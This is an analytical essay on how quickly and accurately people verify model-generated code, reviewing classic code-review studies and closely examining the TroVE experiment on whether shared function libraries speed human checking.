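# How fast humans can verify model-generated code, and whether reusable functions help

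## How people check code and how the checking is measured

In code review, a person reads a program to check whether it does what it should. Software companies have organised such reviews since the 1970s, and researchers have measured how quickly people do them and how much they miss. Both matter more now that language models write programs much faster than anyone can read them. One proposed remedy is to have the model build its programs from a small set of shared, named functions, so that a person checks each function once and has shorter programs left to read. Whether this helps depends on what people do when they check code, and a very small example can show most of that.

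Take a table that lists a park's visitors by year, and a question: by how much per year did the number of visitors change between 2013 and 2016? A model might answer with this program in the language Python, where `df` is the table:

```python
row_a = df[df["Year"] == 2013]
row_b = df[df["Year"] == 2016]
start = row_a["Visitors"].values[0]
end = row_b["Visitors"].values[0]
answer = (end - start) / (2016 - 2013)
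```

The first two lines pick out the row for each year, the next two read the visitor counts, and the last divides the change by the number of years. This is a primitive program, meaning it uses only built-in operations and standard libraries and has no helper functions of its own. A checker has to follow every line, and the dangerous mistakes are small. If the fourth line used `row_a` instead of `row_b`, the program would still run, but the answer would always be zero. This example follows one in *TROVE* (Wang, Neubig and Fried, 2024), which shows a program failing in much the same way. That program reads the row for 2015 instead of the row for 2016, and every other step is correct.

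The same question, solved a second time:

```python
answer = calc_rate_of_change(df, "Year", "Visitors", 2013, 2016)
```

Here `calc_rate_of_change` is a function, a named piece of code that takes some inputs and hands back a result. Its body sits somewhere else:

```python
def calc_rate_of_change(table, time_col, value_col, t1, t2):
    start = table[table[time_col] == t1][value_col].values[0]
    end = table[table[time_col] == t2][value_col].values[0]
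    return (end - start) / (t2 - t1)
```

A call site is a place in a program where a function is used. A reusable function is one written for many programs to call, and a library is a collection of them (Wang and colleagues call theirs a toolbox). If only one program ever calls a function, it is a single-use function. It probably helps the checker little, because the checker still has to read its body as well as the call.

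Someone who already trusts the function's body only has to check the line that calls it. That line still takes some thought because it has five inputs. The reader has to check that "Visitors" is the right column and that the years are correct and in the order the function expects. Swapping the two years doesn't change the result, since both differences change sign and the signs cancel, but nobody could know that from the call alone. Naming the wrong column makes the result wrong, and the program will still run.

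Verification is the checker's judgement that the program does or doesn't do what was asked. Computer scientists also use the word for machine-checked proof, in which software confirms a mathematical argument about the code. That is a different activity and requires different resources.

### Time, accuracy and the base rate

Two numbers describe a checker's work on short programs: time per program and detection accuracy, the share of programs the checker correctly labels right or wrong. Wang and colleagues recorded both for six people. For longer code, researchers usually report the review rate in lines per hour and the share of known defects the reviewer found.

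Checking time and accuracy mean little without each other. Anyone can approve a program in one second, and looking longer doesn't guarantee finding its faults. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) found that 32 practitioners fixed their eyes for up to 60% longer on code labelled "LLM-generated". The study did not score whether anyone spotted the planted faults, so it is unclear whether the extra time helped.

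Detection accuracy can also be misleading. If 80 out of 100 programs are wrong, a checker who labels them all wrong without reading them scores 80%, higher than a careful reader who judges 78 correctly. An accuracy figure is therefore almost impossible to interpret without the base rate, which is the share of programs that are wrong.

The arithmetic is short. Let *w* be the share of programs that are wrong. Let *a* be the false acceptance rate, the share of wrong programs that the checker passes, and *r* the false rejection rate, the share of right programs that the checker turns down. Then

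accuracy = *w*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *w*)(1 − *r*)

A checker who rejects everything has *a* = 0 and *r* = 1, which gives an accuracy of *w*. Accepting everything gives an accuracy of 1 − *w*. To do better than both, a checker must exceed the larger of *w* and 1 − *w*, which may be well above 50%.

People's error rates on correct and incorrect code can differ a lot. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) reports an experiment in which 86 Python programmers judged model-written assertions, lines of code that state what should be true at a given point in a program. They judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, no better than chance, and were about equally confident in both. At these rates, the same people would score 62% if half the assertions were wrong, 54% if 80% were wrong, and about 72% if 10% were wrong.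 Only the first score is higher than they would get by giving every assertion the more common verdict.

A more useful figure for whoever relies on the result is the share of errors among the items that pass. Start with a pile in which 20% are wrong and apply the same rates. The checker lets through 51% of the wrong items and 74% of the right ones, and about 15% of what gets through is wrong. All that reading has brought the error share down from 20% to 15%. (Assertions are not whole programs, and the rates may not carry over. The point is how little a middling accuracy can buy.)

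False acceptance usually does more harm than false rejection, at least in an audit, where the purpose is to find what is wrong. A second look will probably clear a program that was wrongly rejected, but nobody looks again at one that was wrongly accepted until the error does some damage. *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) gives a rough idea of the difference. In Fagan's experience at IBM, correcting an error late in a project took 10 to 100 times as much effort as correcting it early. If false acceptance is worse than false rejection by the same ratio, the checker should reject any program whose probability of being wrong exceeds 1/(1 + ratio), which is about 9% at a ratio of 10 and 1% at a ratio of 100. Most people surely tolerate a higher chance of error when they decide that code looks fine.

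False rejections add up when most programs are correct, and measuring them requires accurate labels. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) repeated an earlier study that used language models as reviewers. When the prompt asked for explanations and fixes, the models rejected 20.3% of the programs labelled correct. Some of those labels were wrong because one benchmark's released checking code had never run the tests. With corrected labels, the figure was 5.9%. At that rate, if 10 of 100 submissions are buggy, about five of the 90 correct programs are still rejected. Farrag tested models, but any study of people that uses a benchmark's labels is also affected by any errors in them.

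### How fast people read, and how much they miss

The measured speeds start with Fagan's inspections, which were deliberately slow. Four people take part: a moderator, the designer, the coder and a tester. Each studies the material alone before they meet. In the meeting, one person paraphrases the program aloud, piece by piece, while the others look for errors, which are recorded and fixed later. For systems programs, the kind that make up an operating system, Fagan gives rates of 125 lines an hour for preparation and 150 for the meeting. For the team of four, that comes to about 59 person-hours per thousand lines, or 17 lines per person-hour. Fagan called these rates conservative. Inspection of a business program at the insurer Aetna was four to six times faster, at 709 statements an hour in preparation and 539 in the meeting. Fagan also limited sessions to two hours because teams found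 fewer errors after that.

Fagan defined error detection efficiency as the percentage of the errors in a product before inspection that the inspection finds. At Aetna, inspections found 38 of 46 errors per thousand statements, or 82%. Testing found the other eight, and six months of use turned up no more. In a systems programming case, the share was about two thirds. Both figures combine a design inspection with a code inspection, so either step alone found a smaller share. The total includes only errors that somebody eventually noticed, so these shares are upper bounds. Fagan also used the measure to estimate how many errors remain, and this practical rule still holds. If inspections catch half of all errors and one has caught ten, ten more probably remain.

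Faster reading seems to catch fewer defects, but a simple comparison cannot show that speed is the cause, since better programmers might both read more slowly and find more. In *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, Kemerer and Paulk (2009) tried to separate the effects of speed and ability. They analysed two sets of 371 and 246 programs from the Personal Software Process, a training scheme in which programmers log their time and defects and review their own work. Review rate still affected the share of defects removed after accounting for the developer's ability. At 200 lines an hour or slower, individual reviews caught more than half of the defects in code and nearly two thirds of those in designs. A later analysis of similar course data, *Quality Is Free, Personal Reviews Improve Software Quality at No Cost* (2016), reports a lower figure for design reviews, which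 caught 53% of the defects introduced during design.

The best-known figures come from Cisco, but they are weaker evidence than their fame suggests. In CM Crossroads, the software company Smart Bear described 2,500 reviews of 3.2 million lines by 50 developers over ten months in 2005 and 2006. It advised reviewing no more than 200 to 400 lines at a time, at under 300 to 500 lines an hour, for 60 to 90 minutes at most. According to a passage from the fuller account, quoted on mikeconley.ca, reviewers who went faster than 450 lines an hour found fewer defects per line than average in 87% of cases. Smart Bear's founder, Jason Cohen, told Dr. Dobb's that these were ordinary working reviews of production code, with no meetings or print-outs, which strengthens the evidence.

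But nobody knew how many defects the code contained. Smart Bear measured defects found per thousand lines, and a low number can mean a careless reviewer or clean code. When developers annotated their code before review, reviewers found hardly any defects, either because the developers had caught their own mistakes while annotating or because the notes had made the reviewers less careful. Smart Bear read through 300 such reviews and decided on the first explanation, which may well be right, but it could not have determined this from the density figures. Smart Bear also sold the tool that the developers used. And 3.2 million lines over 2,500 reviews is an average of 1,280 lines per review, over three times the recommended maximum, so either a few enormous reviews account for much of the total or Cisco's developers often reviewed far more code at once than recommended.

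In *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance* (2019), Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli had 50 developers, 46 of them professionals, review one small and two large changes to a text editor that none of them had worked on. The researchers had planted most of the defects and knew about the rest, so the total was known. The lines per hour below are calculated from the developers' mean review times and the number of lines on screen.

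| Change | Lines shown | Defects | Mean time | Lines per hour | Defects found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 31 | 3 | 8.5 minutes | about 220 | 59% |
| Large, mostly new logic | 233 | 10 | 26.9 minutes | about 520 | 35% |
| Large, with much moved code | 490 | 9 | 23.9 minutes | about 1,230 | 35% |

Because some defects are harder to find than others, Baum and colleagues also compared how often reviewers caught one particular kind, swapped arguments in a function call, in small and large changes. Reviewers caught it in the small change 38 times out of 50 (76%). When the change with the moved code was their first large one, they caught a defect of the same kind 9 times out of 25 (36%). This defect is an error at a call site, which a reader still has to check even after trusting the function's body. Baum and colleagues call it a delocalized defect because a reader finds it by combining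 two separate places in the code. People with more working memory were somewhat better at finding delocalized defects but no better at finding others. Time spent was a stronger predictor than working memory.

People read the large changes two to five times faster than the small one, so the experiment can't separate the effect of size from the effect of speed. The small change also always came first, when everyone was fresh, but the drop in the share of bugs caught was about as large in the first large review as in the second, which suggests tiredness wasn't the main cause. The code was unfamiliar to everyone and had far more bugs than usual. Of the 92 people who submitted the small review, only 50 finished the experiment, and those who left had done worse on that review, so the averages probably overstate how well a typical developer would do. Lines per hour can also be misleading. Reviewers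 went through one large change more than twice as fast as the other and caught the same share of bugs, presumably because moved code takes less thought.

Long changes also fare badly because some files come late in the list and some reviewers skimp on the first read. *Assessing the Impact of File Ordering Strategies on Code Review Process* (2023) cites a 2022 finding by Fregnan and colleagues that reviewers are less likely to notice a bug in a file further down the list. Rahman and Codabux, in *Breaking the Alphabet*, report that developers want tools to group files by how they depend on each other. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* describes a 2006 eye-tracking experiment in which reviewers scanned the whole program before going into detail. Those who cut the scan short took longer to find the defect, and a 2012 replication found the same.

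In a more recent experiment, reported in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) planted 48 issues in 12 programs of 75 to 528 lines and collected 72 reviews from 29 developers. Reviewers working alone found a median of 50% of the issues, near the middle of the earlier results. This figure is not quite comparable with the table above, because most of the issues concerned maintenance, such as duplicated code or a misleading comment, and a minority were bugs.

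Tufano and colleagues asked each developer to do three code reviews: one alone, one starting from a review written by ChatGPT, and one starting from a review that listed every planted issue. With ChatGPT's review, the developers found a median of 50% of the issues, the same as when they worked alone, and they saved no time. ChatGPT's review already listed 42% of the issues on average, and the developers mostly stayed with the lines it pointed to. With the complete review, they reported nearly all the issues but were still no faster, because they had to check each comment against the code.

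As a rough human baseline, one careful person reading a few hundred lines of unfamiliar code misses about half of the defects, and more when hurried. Four people who inspect both the design and the code may miss a fifth to a third, but they need many times more person-hours.

### Three jobs under one name

Much of the confusion about speed arises because people use "review" for jobs of very different sizes. In the smallest job, the checker gets a question and a short program, like the one about park visitors, and judges whether the answer is right or wrong. Wang and colleagues' evaluators took well under a minute on average to do this. The program's style hardly matters because nobody will maintain it.

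Approving a change to a codebase takes longer per line. The change is usually a pull request, which a colleague normally reviews before it joins the shared code. Participants in the experiment by Baum and colleagues took over eight minutes to check 31 lines for correctness alone. Reviewers at work also consider how easily people can understand and change the code later. Such concerns made up 77% of the issues reviewers raised in earlier research cited by Tufano and colleagues, while the other 23% were about what the code did. Teams also use reviews to spread knowledge of the code. However, the reviewer can trust most of the surrounding system, since somebody presumably approved it before.

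An auditor of a whole system can't take that on trust, and Fagan's rates are the nearest guide to how long the work takes. At 150 lines an hour, in the two two-hour sessions a day that Fagan allowed, a team of four covers 600 lines a day. A system of 100,000 lines would need 167 working days of meetings. Including preparation, the team would spend nearly 5,900 person-hours, about three years of one person's work, and would still miss some errors.

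How much of a reusable function a person reads depends on the job. Someone judging a single answer may never open the function's body, and may be relying on a check that another person made or on none at all. Someone reviewing a change reads the body if the change touches it. An auditor has to read the body once, regardless of the function's name, and then look at every call site in the system. The seconds saved per program when judging single answers therefore can't simply be multiplied to estimate the days saved in an audit.

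## The experiment that timed people checking programs built on reusable functions

Only one published study seems to have timed people as they checked programs built on reusable functions. In it, Wang and colleagues asked six people to judge programs that answer questions about tables. Participants took an average of 17.5 seconds to judge a program from TroVE, a system with a shared function library, and 25.5 seconds to judge one built only from primitive functions. They also judged the TroVE programs correctly more often. How far these results support shared functions in general depends partly on how TroVE selects its functions and programs.

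### How TroVE builds its library

TroVE takes questions one at a time, starting with an empty library. It has no access to the right answers, and its language model gets no extra training. For each question, the model works in three modes. In IMPORT mode, the prompt lists the library's functions for the model to use in its solution. In CREATE mode, the model writes a new function and a program that calls it. In SKIP mode, it writes a primitive program. The model writes five programs in each mode, for 15 candidates per question. Wang and colleagues first tried letting the model choose one mode per question, but the results were much worse.

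TroVE then picks one of the 15 programs without access to the correct answer. It runs them all, discards any that crash and looks for the most common answer. If 11 programs run, and six print 12, three print 15 and two print something else, TroVE keeps the six that print 12 and picks the one with the fewest operations. It counts operations by turning each expression into a tree and adding up the depths of the trees. If two programs tie, it picks the one the model wrote first. TroVE adds a new function to the library only if the model wrote it along with the chosen program.

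Every 200 questions, TroVE deletes the functions that programs have used fewer than ½ log₁₀(*n*) times, where *n* is the number of questions so far. This threshold is 1.15 after 200 questions and 1.82 after 4,344, the size of the dataset in the human study, so on that dataset the rule deletes any function used fewer than twice. The effect is the same for up to 10,000 questions. A useful function added just before a deletion round can therefore be removed before another program uses it.

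When TroVE deletes a function that earlier solutions relied on, it writes those solutions again in the IMPORT and SKIP modes. Fewer than 5% of questions needed this. Trimming made libraries 74% to 90% smaller. On the dataset in the human study, the final library had 11 entries, few enough for a person to learn. *Library Learning Doesn't* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2024) points out that TroVE also stores import statements (lines that load a standard library), so some of the entries may not be functions. One function that TroVE wrote for table questions, `get_match_after_condition`, finds the row that meets a condition and returns a value from the row below it.

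### The two methods for comparison

Wang and colleagues compared TroVE with two simpler methods. PRIMITIVE does only what SKIP mode does. INSTANCE prompts the model to write new helper functions for each question and use them in the answer. It handles each question separately, so a program can't call a function written for another question.

For the question about park visitors, PRIMITIVE would produce something like the five-line program shown earlier. INSTANCE would define `calc_rate_of_change` and call it, then write a new definition from scratch for the next park. TroVE would produce only the call, provided the function was already in its library. Comparing PRIMITIVE with INSTANCE should show how helper functions affect checking, and comparing INSTANCE with TroVE should show the added effect of sharing them.

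Neither comparison is quite that simple, because TroVE can choose a program from any mode. Some of its programs were presumably primitive ones from SKIP mode, and others came with a new function. Wang and colleagues don't report the proportions.

INSTANCE produced only 537 functions for 4,344 questions, when one might expect thousands. The prompt made helpers optional, so many programs may have had none. But INSTANCE programs were as short as TroVE's by operation count, which suggests that most of them did call helpers and that the total of 537 counts functions with the same name as one. If so, the evaluators may have seen many familiar names in INSTANCE programs too, but they couldn't assume that the code behind a name was the same as last time.

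### What the six evaluators did

The programs came from WikiTableQuestions (WTQ), a dataset of questions about Wikipedia tables. Wang and colleagues chose it because functions for tables were more complex than those for their mathematics and image tasks, and because it ranked second in difficulty among their three table datasets. They picked 100 examples at random and asked the evaluators to judge solutions from all three methods. The model that wrote the programs was presumably CodeLlama 7B, a small open model from 2023, since they ran GPT-4 on only three datasets and WTQ wasn't one of them.

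The first five rows below are Wang and colleagues' figures, with standard deviations in brackets. The last three follow from them.

| | PRIMITIVE | INSTANCE | TroVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs with the right answer, all of WTQ | 20% | 17% | 21% |
| Operations per program, all of WTQ | 24.3 | 8.4 | 9.2 |
| Functions in the library | none | 537 | 11 |
| Detection accuracy | 0.77 (0.109) | 0.88 (0.024) | 0.87 (0.057) |
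| Mean time per program | 25.5 s (6.7) | 30.7 s (12.8) | 17.5 s (4.9) |
| Programs checked per hour | 141 | 117 | 206 |
| Correct judgements per hour | 109 | 103 | 179 |
| Wrong judgements per hour | 32 | 14 | 27 |

In their abstract, Wang and colleagues describe verification with TroVE as "31% faster and 13% more accurate" than with the baselines. The 31% is the fall in time from 25.5 to 17.5 seconds, which means 46% more programs checked per hour. The 13% is the relative gain in accuracy over PRIMITIVE only, from 0.77 to 0.87, or 10 percentage points. Verification was faster with TroVE than with either baseline, but evaluators were marginally more accurate with INSTANCE.

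People made 65% more correct judgements per hour when checking TroVE's programs than when checking PRIMITIVE's. This measure combines speed and accuracy, but someone who rejected every program without reading it would score far higher. It also gives false acceptances and false rejections equal weight.

### Names seem to help accuracy, and sharing seems to save time

Checkers were about 10 points more accurate when programs had helper functions, whether shared or single-use, than when they had none. They took less time with shared functions but more time with single-use ones. A plausible explanation is that named steps make mistakes easier to notice, even when the checker has never seen the function before, and that sharing saves the checker from reading a new function body every time.

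The operation counts fit this reading quite well. If checking time consists of a fixed part, for reading the question and the table, plus a constant amount per operation, the PRIMITIVE and TroVE results imply about 12.6 seconds of fixed time and half a second per operation. An INSTANCE program, with 8.4 operations, should then take about 17 seconds, but it took 30.7. The extra 13.6 seconds would be enough to read about 26 more operations, roughly as many as in a whole PRIMITIVE program. That is about what we would expect if the evaluators also read the helper's body, since the count appears to cover only the main program and not the bodies of its functions. This calculation is rough because a line can be fitted to any two points, and the counts are averages over all of WTQ, not over the 100 examples.

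Sharing functions can save time only if the same ones recur. They rarely did on mathematics problems, where Berlot-Attwell and colleagues found three successful reuses in 3,201 questions. TroVE seems to reuse functions more often on table questions. *Is This LLM Library Learning?* (Berlot-Attwell, Sesterhenn and colleagues, 2026) reports that when TroVE was run on WTQ with a newer model, Llama 3.1, several functions each appeared hundreds of times in correct programs. So the evaluators probably saw some functions repeatedly, though nobody has published how often.

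Wang and colleagues don't report whether the evaluators saw the bodies of TroVE's functions. If they saw only the calls, they took just 17.5 seconds because they had less to read, and they were trusting the functions without checking them. It is also unclear whether the evaluators studied the library beforehand, or whether anyone timed that. Reading 11 short functions wouldn't take long, but whether it saves time overall depends on how many programs a person then checks.

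### How firm the differences are

Six evaluators is a very small sample. The standard deviations appear to describe the spread among them, which allows a crude test. If a separate group of six had checked each method, the 95% confidence interval for TroVE's time advantage over PRIMITIVE would run from about 0.4 to 15.6 seconds. For accuracy, it would run from about 2 points worse to 22 points better. INSTANCE took longer than PRIMITIVE, but the difference could easily be chance, with an interval from 8 seconds faster to 19 seconds slower.

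This test is probably too pessimistic about TroVE, because the same six people judged programs from all three methods. Comparing each person's results across the methods would remove the differences between fast and slow readers. Wang and colleagues publish the individual results only as a chart, but they report that most evaluators were fastest with TroVE and that all but one were more accurate with it. Five out of six is suggestive, but six coin tosses would split at least that unevenly, in either direction, 22% of the time. Wang and colleagues mention that performance may vary with programming expertise, but they don't describe the evaluators' experience.

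The paper's appendix also doesn't match its table. According to the appendix, PRIMITIVE took 8.2 seconds longer than TroVE, and INSTANCE took 10.8 seconds longer than PRIMITIVE. The table puts the first gap at 8.0 seconds, which is close, but the second at 5.2 seconds, about half the appendix's figure.

A possible explanation is that the appendix gives averages for "most people" and leaves out one evaluator who, unlike the rest, was faster with INSTANCE than with PRIMITIVE. For five people to average 10.8 seconds slower with INSTANCE and all six to average 5.2 seconds slower, the sixth must have been about 23 seconds faster. That person would also have been nearly 16 seconds faster with INSTANCE than with TroVE. This would account for the wide spread in the INSTANCE times, which Wang and colleagues attribute mainly to this one person. It would also mean that single-use functions slowed the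 other five down much more than the table suggests, and that at least one person worked in a completely different way. But this is a guess, and the 10.8 may be a mistake.

### Most of the programs were wrong

The evaluators' accuracy may be less impressive than it looks, because most of the programs were probably wrong. On all of WTQ, PRIMITIVE, INSTANCE and TroVE gave the right answer only 20%, 17% and 21% of the time. If the 100 examples were typical, a person who called every program wrong without reading it would score about 0.80 on PRIMITIVE, 0.83 on INSTANCE and 0.79 on TroVE. The evaluators scored 0.77, 0.88 and 0.87, so they may have done slightly worse than that person on PRIMITIVE and perhaps 5 and 8 points better on the other two.

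This is an inference, because Wang and colleagues don't give the share of correct programs in their sample. A random sample of 100 will often be 4 percentage points off the true share and occasionally 8. The researchers might also have balanced the sample so that half of the programs were correct. Marking every program wrong would then score 0.50, and all three results would look reasonably good.

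The base rates are uncertain too. Wang and colleagues ran each method five times and reported the best run. When Berlot-Attwell and colleagues repeated the work in 2026 with the same CodeLlama model, TroVE averaged only 14.7% on WTQ, while prompting the model directly, as PRIMITIVE does, averaged 20.0%. With 14.7% of programs right, calling everything wrong would score 0.85, and the evaluators' 0.87 would be hardly any better. (The re-run used a slightly different voting procedure, so its programs weren't exactly the ones the evaluators saw.)

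The accuracy figures also don't separate false acceptances from false rejections. For TroVE, an accuracy of 0.87 means 13 mistaken judgements per 100 programs, of which 21 are correct. If all 13 mistakes were false acceptances, the evaluators approved 34 programs, and 38% of those were wrong. If all 13 were false rejections, they approved only eight programs, all correct, and rejected the other 13 correct ones. For PRIMITIVE, if every mistake was a false acceptance, they approved 43 programs per 100, and more than half of those (23) were wrong.

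Some of the evaluators' "mistakes" may have been reasonable judgements. Wang and colleagues' automatic scoring requires text output to match the expected answer exactly, and WTQ tables contain many untidy entries, such as amounts with a dollar sign. If the study used the same scoring, a program that found the right cell but printed it in the wrong format could count as wrong, and an evaluator who approved it would lose a point.

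### Other reasons the library programs may have been quicker

After the vote, TroVE picks the simplest program that gives the winning answer, and the released code seems to favor short programs even more. Sesterhenn, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues (2025), in *A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TROVE on MATH*, found that the code votes in two rounds. It picks one of the five programs from each mode, then chooses among those three. If all three give different answers, it picks the one with the fewest operations. This probably happened often, because the model is wrong about 80% of the time.

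On mathematics problems, Sesterhenn and colleagues came closest to reproducing PRIMITIVE's published scores by giving it one attempt per question, and they concluded that it had originally had far fewer attempts than TroVE's 15. TroVE's programs may therefore be short partly because TroVE picked short ones from more candidates. A fairer test would generate 15 PRIMITIVE programs per question, choose among them by the same rule, and time people checking them.

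Length can't fully explain the differences in checking time, though. INSTANCE programs took 13 seconds longer to check than TroVE's, even though they had slightly fewer operations. That gap is hard to explain unless the evaluators had to read the INSTANCE functions and could skip TroVE's.

The order in which people saw the programs might also have affected the results. If the evaluators judged three programs for the same question, they would know the question and table better by the third, and might remember the answer. Wang and colleagues list the methods as PRIMITIVE, INSTANCE and TroVE, but don't say in what order people saw them or whether that order varied. If people saw them in the order listed, practice could explain some of the improvement in accuracy and some of TroVE's speed, but not why INSTANCE, the second method, was the slowest.

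The three sets of programs also contained different mistakes. A weak model with a library might call a function clearly unrelated to the question, which anyone could reject in a few seconds. The same model writing a primitive program might get one row number wrong in an otherwise sensible calculation, which takes much longer to find. If so, evaluators would be faster and more accurate with TroVE because its mistakes were more obvious, and this advantage might disappear with a better model whose calls look sensible even when they are wrong. An experiment could test this explanation by planting the same mistake in both versions of a program, as Baum and colleagues planted defects in their code changes.

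WTQ was also a favourable dataset for the study, because TroVE shortened programs more there than on any of the other 10 datasets Wang and colleagues tested, from 24.3 operations to 9.2. On the image questions, programs shrank only from 24.8 operations to 20.3. In three of the seven mathematics subjects, TroVE's programs were longer than the primitive ones (25.4 operations against 15.1 in geometry), so a saving of 8 seconds would be surprising there.

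### What later studies add

Nobody seems to have repeated the human study. Later researchers have re-run TroVE to measure its accuracy, and on WTQ it was no more accurate than PRIMITIVE, a simpler prompting method. In a single run by Sesterhenn and colleagues, PRIMITIVE's accuracy rose from 18% with one attempt per question to 25% with 15, above the 21% published for TroVE. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues found no such rise. They measured 20.0% for PRIMITIVE with the original number of attempts and 18.7% with 15, both above the 14.7% they measured for TroVE.

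The benefit of faster checking depends on how many of the programs are correct. At the evaluators' speeds, a person can check 206 TroVE programs or 141 primitive ones in an hour. With the published accuracies, about 43 of the TroVE programs and 28 of the primitive ones would be correct. With the 2026 figures, those counts would be 30 and 28, so nearly all the time saved would be spent checking additional wrong programs. This comparison assumes that the share of wrong programs doesn't affect checking times, which may not be true.

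In the closest recent work, Prasad, Austen and colleagues studied people choosing among AI-generated expressions, such as search patterns and access rules. They found that their tool, PICK, worked significantly better than just showing people the candidates, and that it also helped people notice when none was right. Evaluators in the TroVE study faced that situation constantly, but the PICK experiments didn't test whether shared functions make checking faster.

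## When checking a shared function once saves time overall

Somebody has to read a library's functions before anyone can rely on them, so the library adds checking time before it saves any. Whether it saves time overall depends on how many programs use it.

### The break-even point

Suppose a person has *N* programs to check. If they are primitive programs that take *a* seconds each, the total is *N·a*. If they call functions from a library, the person checks the library's *k* functions at *b* seconds each, then the programs at *c* seconds each, for a total of *k·b* + *N·c*. The two totals are equal when the number of programs is

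*N\** = *k·b* / (*a* − *c*)

and beyond that number the library saves time. The top of the fraction is the cost of checking the library, and the bottom is the time saved per program. If *c* is as large as *a*, no number of programs is enough.

In the study by Wang and colleagues, *a* was 25.5 seconds and *c* was 17.5, a saving of 8 seconds per program. TroVE's final library for that dataset had 11 entries. Nobody timed a person checking those entries, so *b* is a guess. If each entry takes 60 seconds, checking the library takes 11 minutes and saves time overall after 83 programs. If each takes 300 seconds, it saves time after 413.

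Reading speeds from other studies give some idea of which guess is better. The body of one TroVE function, `get_match_after_condition`, has six lines. If all 11 were that long, the figures would be:

| Time per function | Where the time comes from | Time for 11 functions | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 seconds | Extra time per INSTANCE program, compared with TroVE | 2.4 minutes | 19 programs |
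| 60 seconds | Assumed | 11 minutes | 83 programs |
| 98 seconds | Six lines at 220 lines an hour, the speed on Baum and colleagues' small change | 18 minutes | 135 programs |
| 300 seconds | Assumed | 55 minutes | 413 programs |
| 21 minutes | Six lines at Fagan's 17 lines per person-hour | 3.9 hours | about 1,750 programs |

For someone checking all 4,344 programs in the dataset, the library saves time overall in every row, because saving 8 seconds per program adds up to more than nine and a half hours. For someone checking 100 programs, the saving is 800 seconds, so the library saves time overall only if checking the functions takes less than 73 seconds each.

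All of this assumes that the 17.5 seconds exclude any checking of function bodies. If the evaluators read the bodies as they went along, that time already includes part of the work of checking the library, and the break-even point comes sooner. The 8-second saving is also uncertain. Its rough confidence interval ran from 0.4 to 15.6 seconds, so at 60 seconds per function, the break-even point could be anywhere from 43 to 1,650 programs.

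The 11 entries are only the functions left after TroVE's trimming. Trimming made libraries 74% to 90% smaller, so there may have been 42 to 110 functions in all. A person who spent 60 seconds checking each function when it first appeared would need 315 to 825 programs to break even. Waiting to check the final library would avoid checking functions that are later deleted, but would leave every program unchecked until then. TroVE also rewrote up to 217 solutions on this dataset after deleting functions, and checking those would take about another hour.

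### Why single-use functions don't pay

If every program has its own function, *k* equals *N*, and the total is *N*(*b* + *c*). More programs no longer help, because each one adds another function to read. Single-use functions save time only if *b* is less than *a* − *c*, which means checking each function in under 8 seconds. The evaluators spent 13 extra seconds per INSTANCE program, so they took about 5 seconds longer per program than they did with primitive code.

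The same reasoning applies to a single function. If a function takes 60 seconds to check and saves 8 seconds per use, it must be used eight times before it saves time overall. On this dataset, TroVE keeps any function with two uses, which save only 16 seconds. That threshold may work for the model, but it is far too low for saving a person's time. An average can also hide functions with too few uses. In *Refactoring Codebases through Library Design* (Kovačič, Lee and colleagues, 2025), about five programs called each library function on average, yet 38% of the functions had only one use.

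Checking a shared function probably takes longer than the 13 seconds in the table. A shared function has to work for whatever its current and future callers pass to it, while a single-use function only has to work for one question about one table.

### Why one check can cover many calls

The formula counts *b* once per function, which is correct only if one check of the body stays valid at every call. The computer scientist Tony Hoare worked out when this condition holds in *Procedures and Parameters* (1971). He built on an idea from 1949, when Alan Turing proposed that a programmer write down definite assertions that can be checked one by one and that together imply the whole program is correct (Apt and Olderog, *Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic*, 2019).

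In today's version of Hoare's notation, {*P*} *S* {*Q*} means that if the statement *P* is true before the code *S* runs, then *Q* is true afterward, provided *S* finishes. *P* is the precondition and *Q* the postcondition. Together they form a function's contract, which states what the function requires from its caller and what it guarantees in return. Hoare's method is to prove once that the function's body meets the contract, using the function's own names for its inputs. At each call, one replaces those names in *P* and *Q* with the actual inputs, and the resulting contract holds for that call without rechecking the body.

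For `calc_rate_of_change`, the function from the park example, *P* might require that the table has exactly one row for each of the two years, that the values are numbers and that the years differ. *Q* would guarantee that the result is the change in value divided by the number of years. Filling in the call's inputs makes *P* a claim about the park's table and turns *Q* into "the answer is the change in visitors from 2013 to 2016, divided by three". The checker has to confirm that *P* is true of this table and that *Q* is what the question asked for. This work is part of *c* because the checker must repeat it for every call.

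*Proofs of Procedures* (Ardis and Clifton, 2010) calls this modular reasoning and shows how it can go wrong. One example is a procedure, `accel`, that adds its input to a stored velocity `v`. Its contract requires a nonzero input and guarantees that the new `v` equals the input plus the old `v`. If a caller passes `v` itself as the input, substituting the names gives "`v` equals `v` plus the old `v`". That implies the old `v` was zero, which the contract forbids. The code is correct, but the substitution confuses the old and new values of `v` because they share a name, a problem called aliasing. Ardis and Clifton prevent it by having the caller copy `v` into a new variable first.

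Other rules permit aliasing, but Cartwright and Oppen (1981) objected to one such set because it required a separate proof of the body for every possible aliasing relationship. There are five possible relationships among three variables and 52 among five, so *b* would be multiplied by numbers like these and most of the saving would disappear.

### One fault in 20 programs

Sharing also changes how errors are distributed. Suppose 20 programs need the same calculation, and the model can either write it separately in each program or write one shared function. Each piece of code is faulty with probability 0.1, and a checker misses a fault with probability 0.3 and correctly fixes any they find. After one check, a piece of code is still faulty with probability 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. If a fault makes every program that uses the code wrong, the expected number of wrong programs is 20 × 0.03 = 0.6 either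 way.

If 20 programs use separate copies whose faults are independent, the chance that at least one copy is wrong is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or 46%. If they share one function, the chance that it is wrong is 3%, but a fault in it makes all 20 programs wrong.

| | Checks needed | Expected wrong programs | Chance of any wrong program | Number wrong when something is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 copies, independent faults | 20 | 0.6 | 46% | usually 1 |
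| 20 copies, half the risk in common | 20 | 0.6 | 28% | usually 1, sometimes all 20 |
| One shared function | 1 | 0.6 | 3% | 20 |
| One shared function, two independent checks | 2 | 0.18 | 0.9% | 20 |

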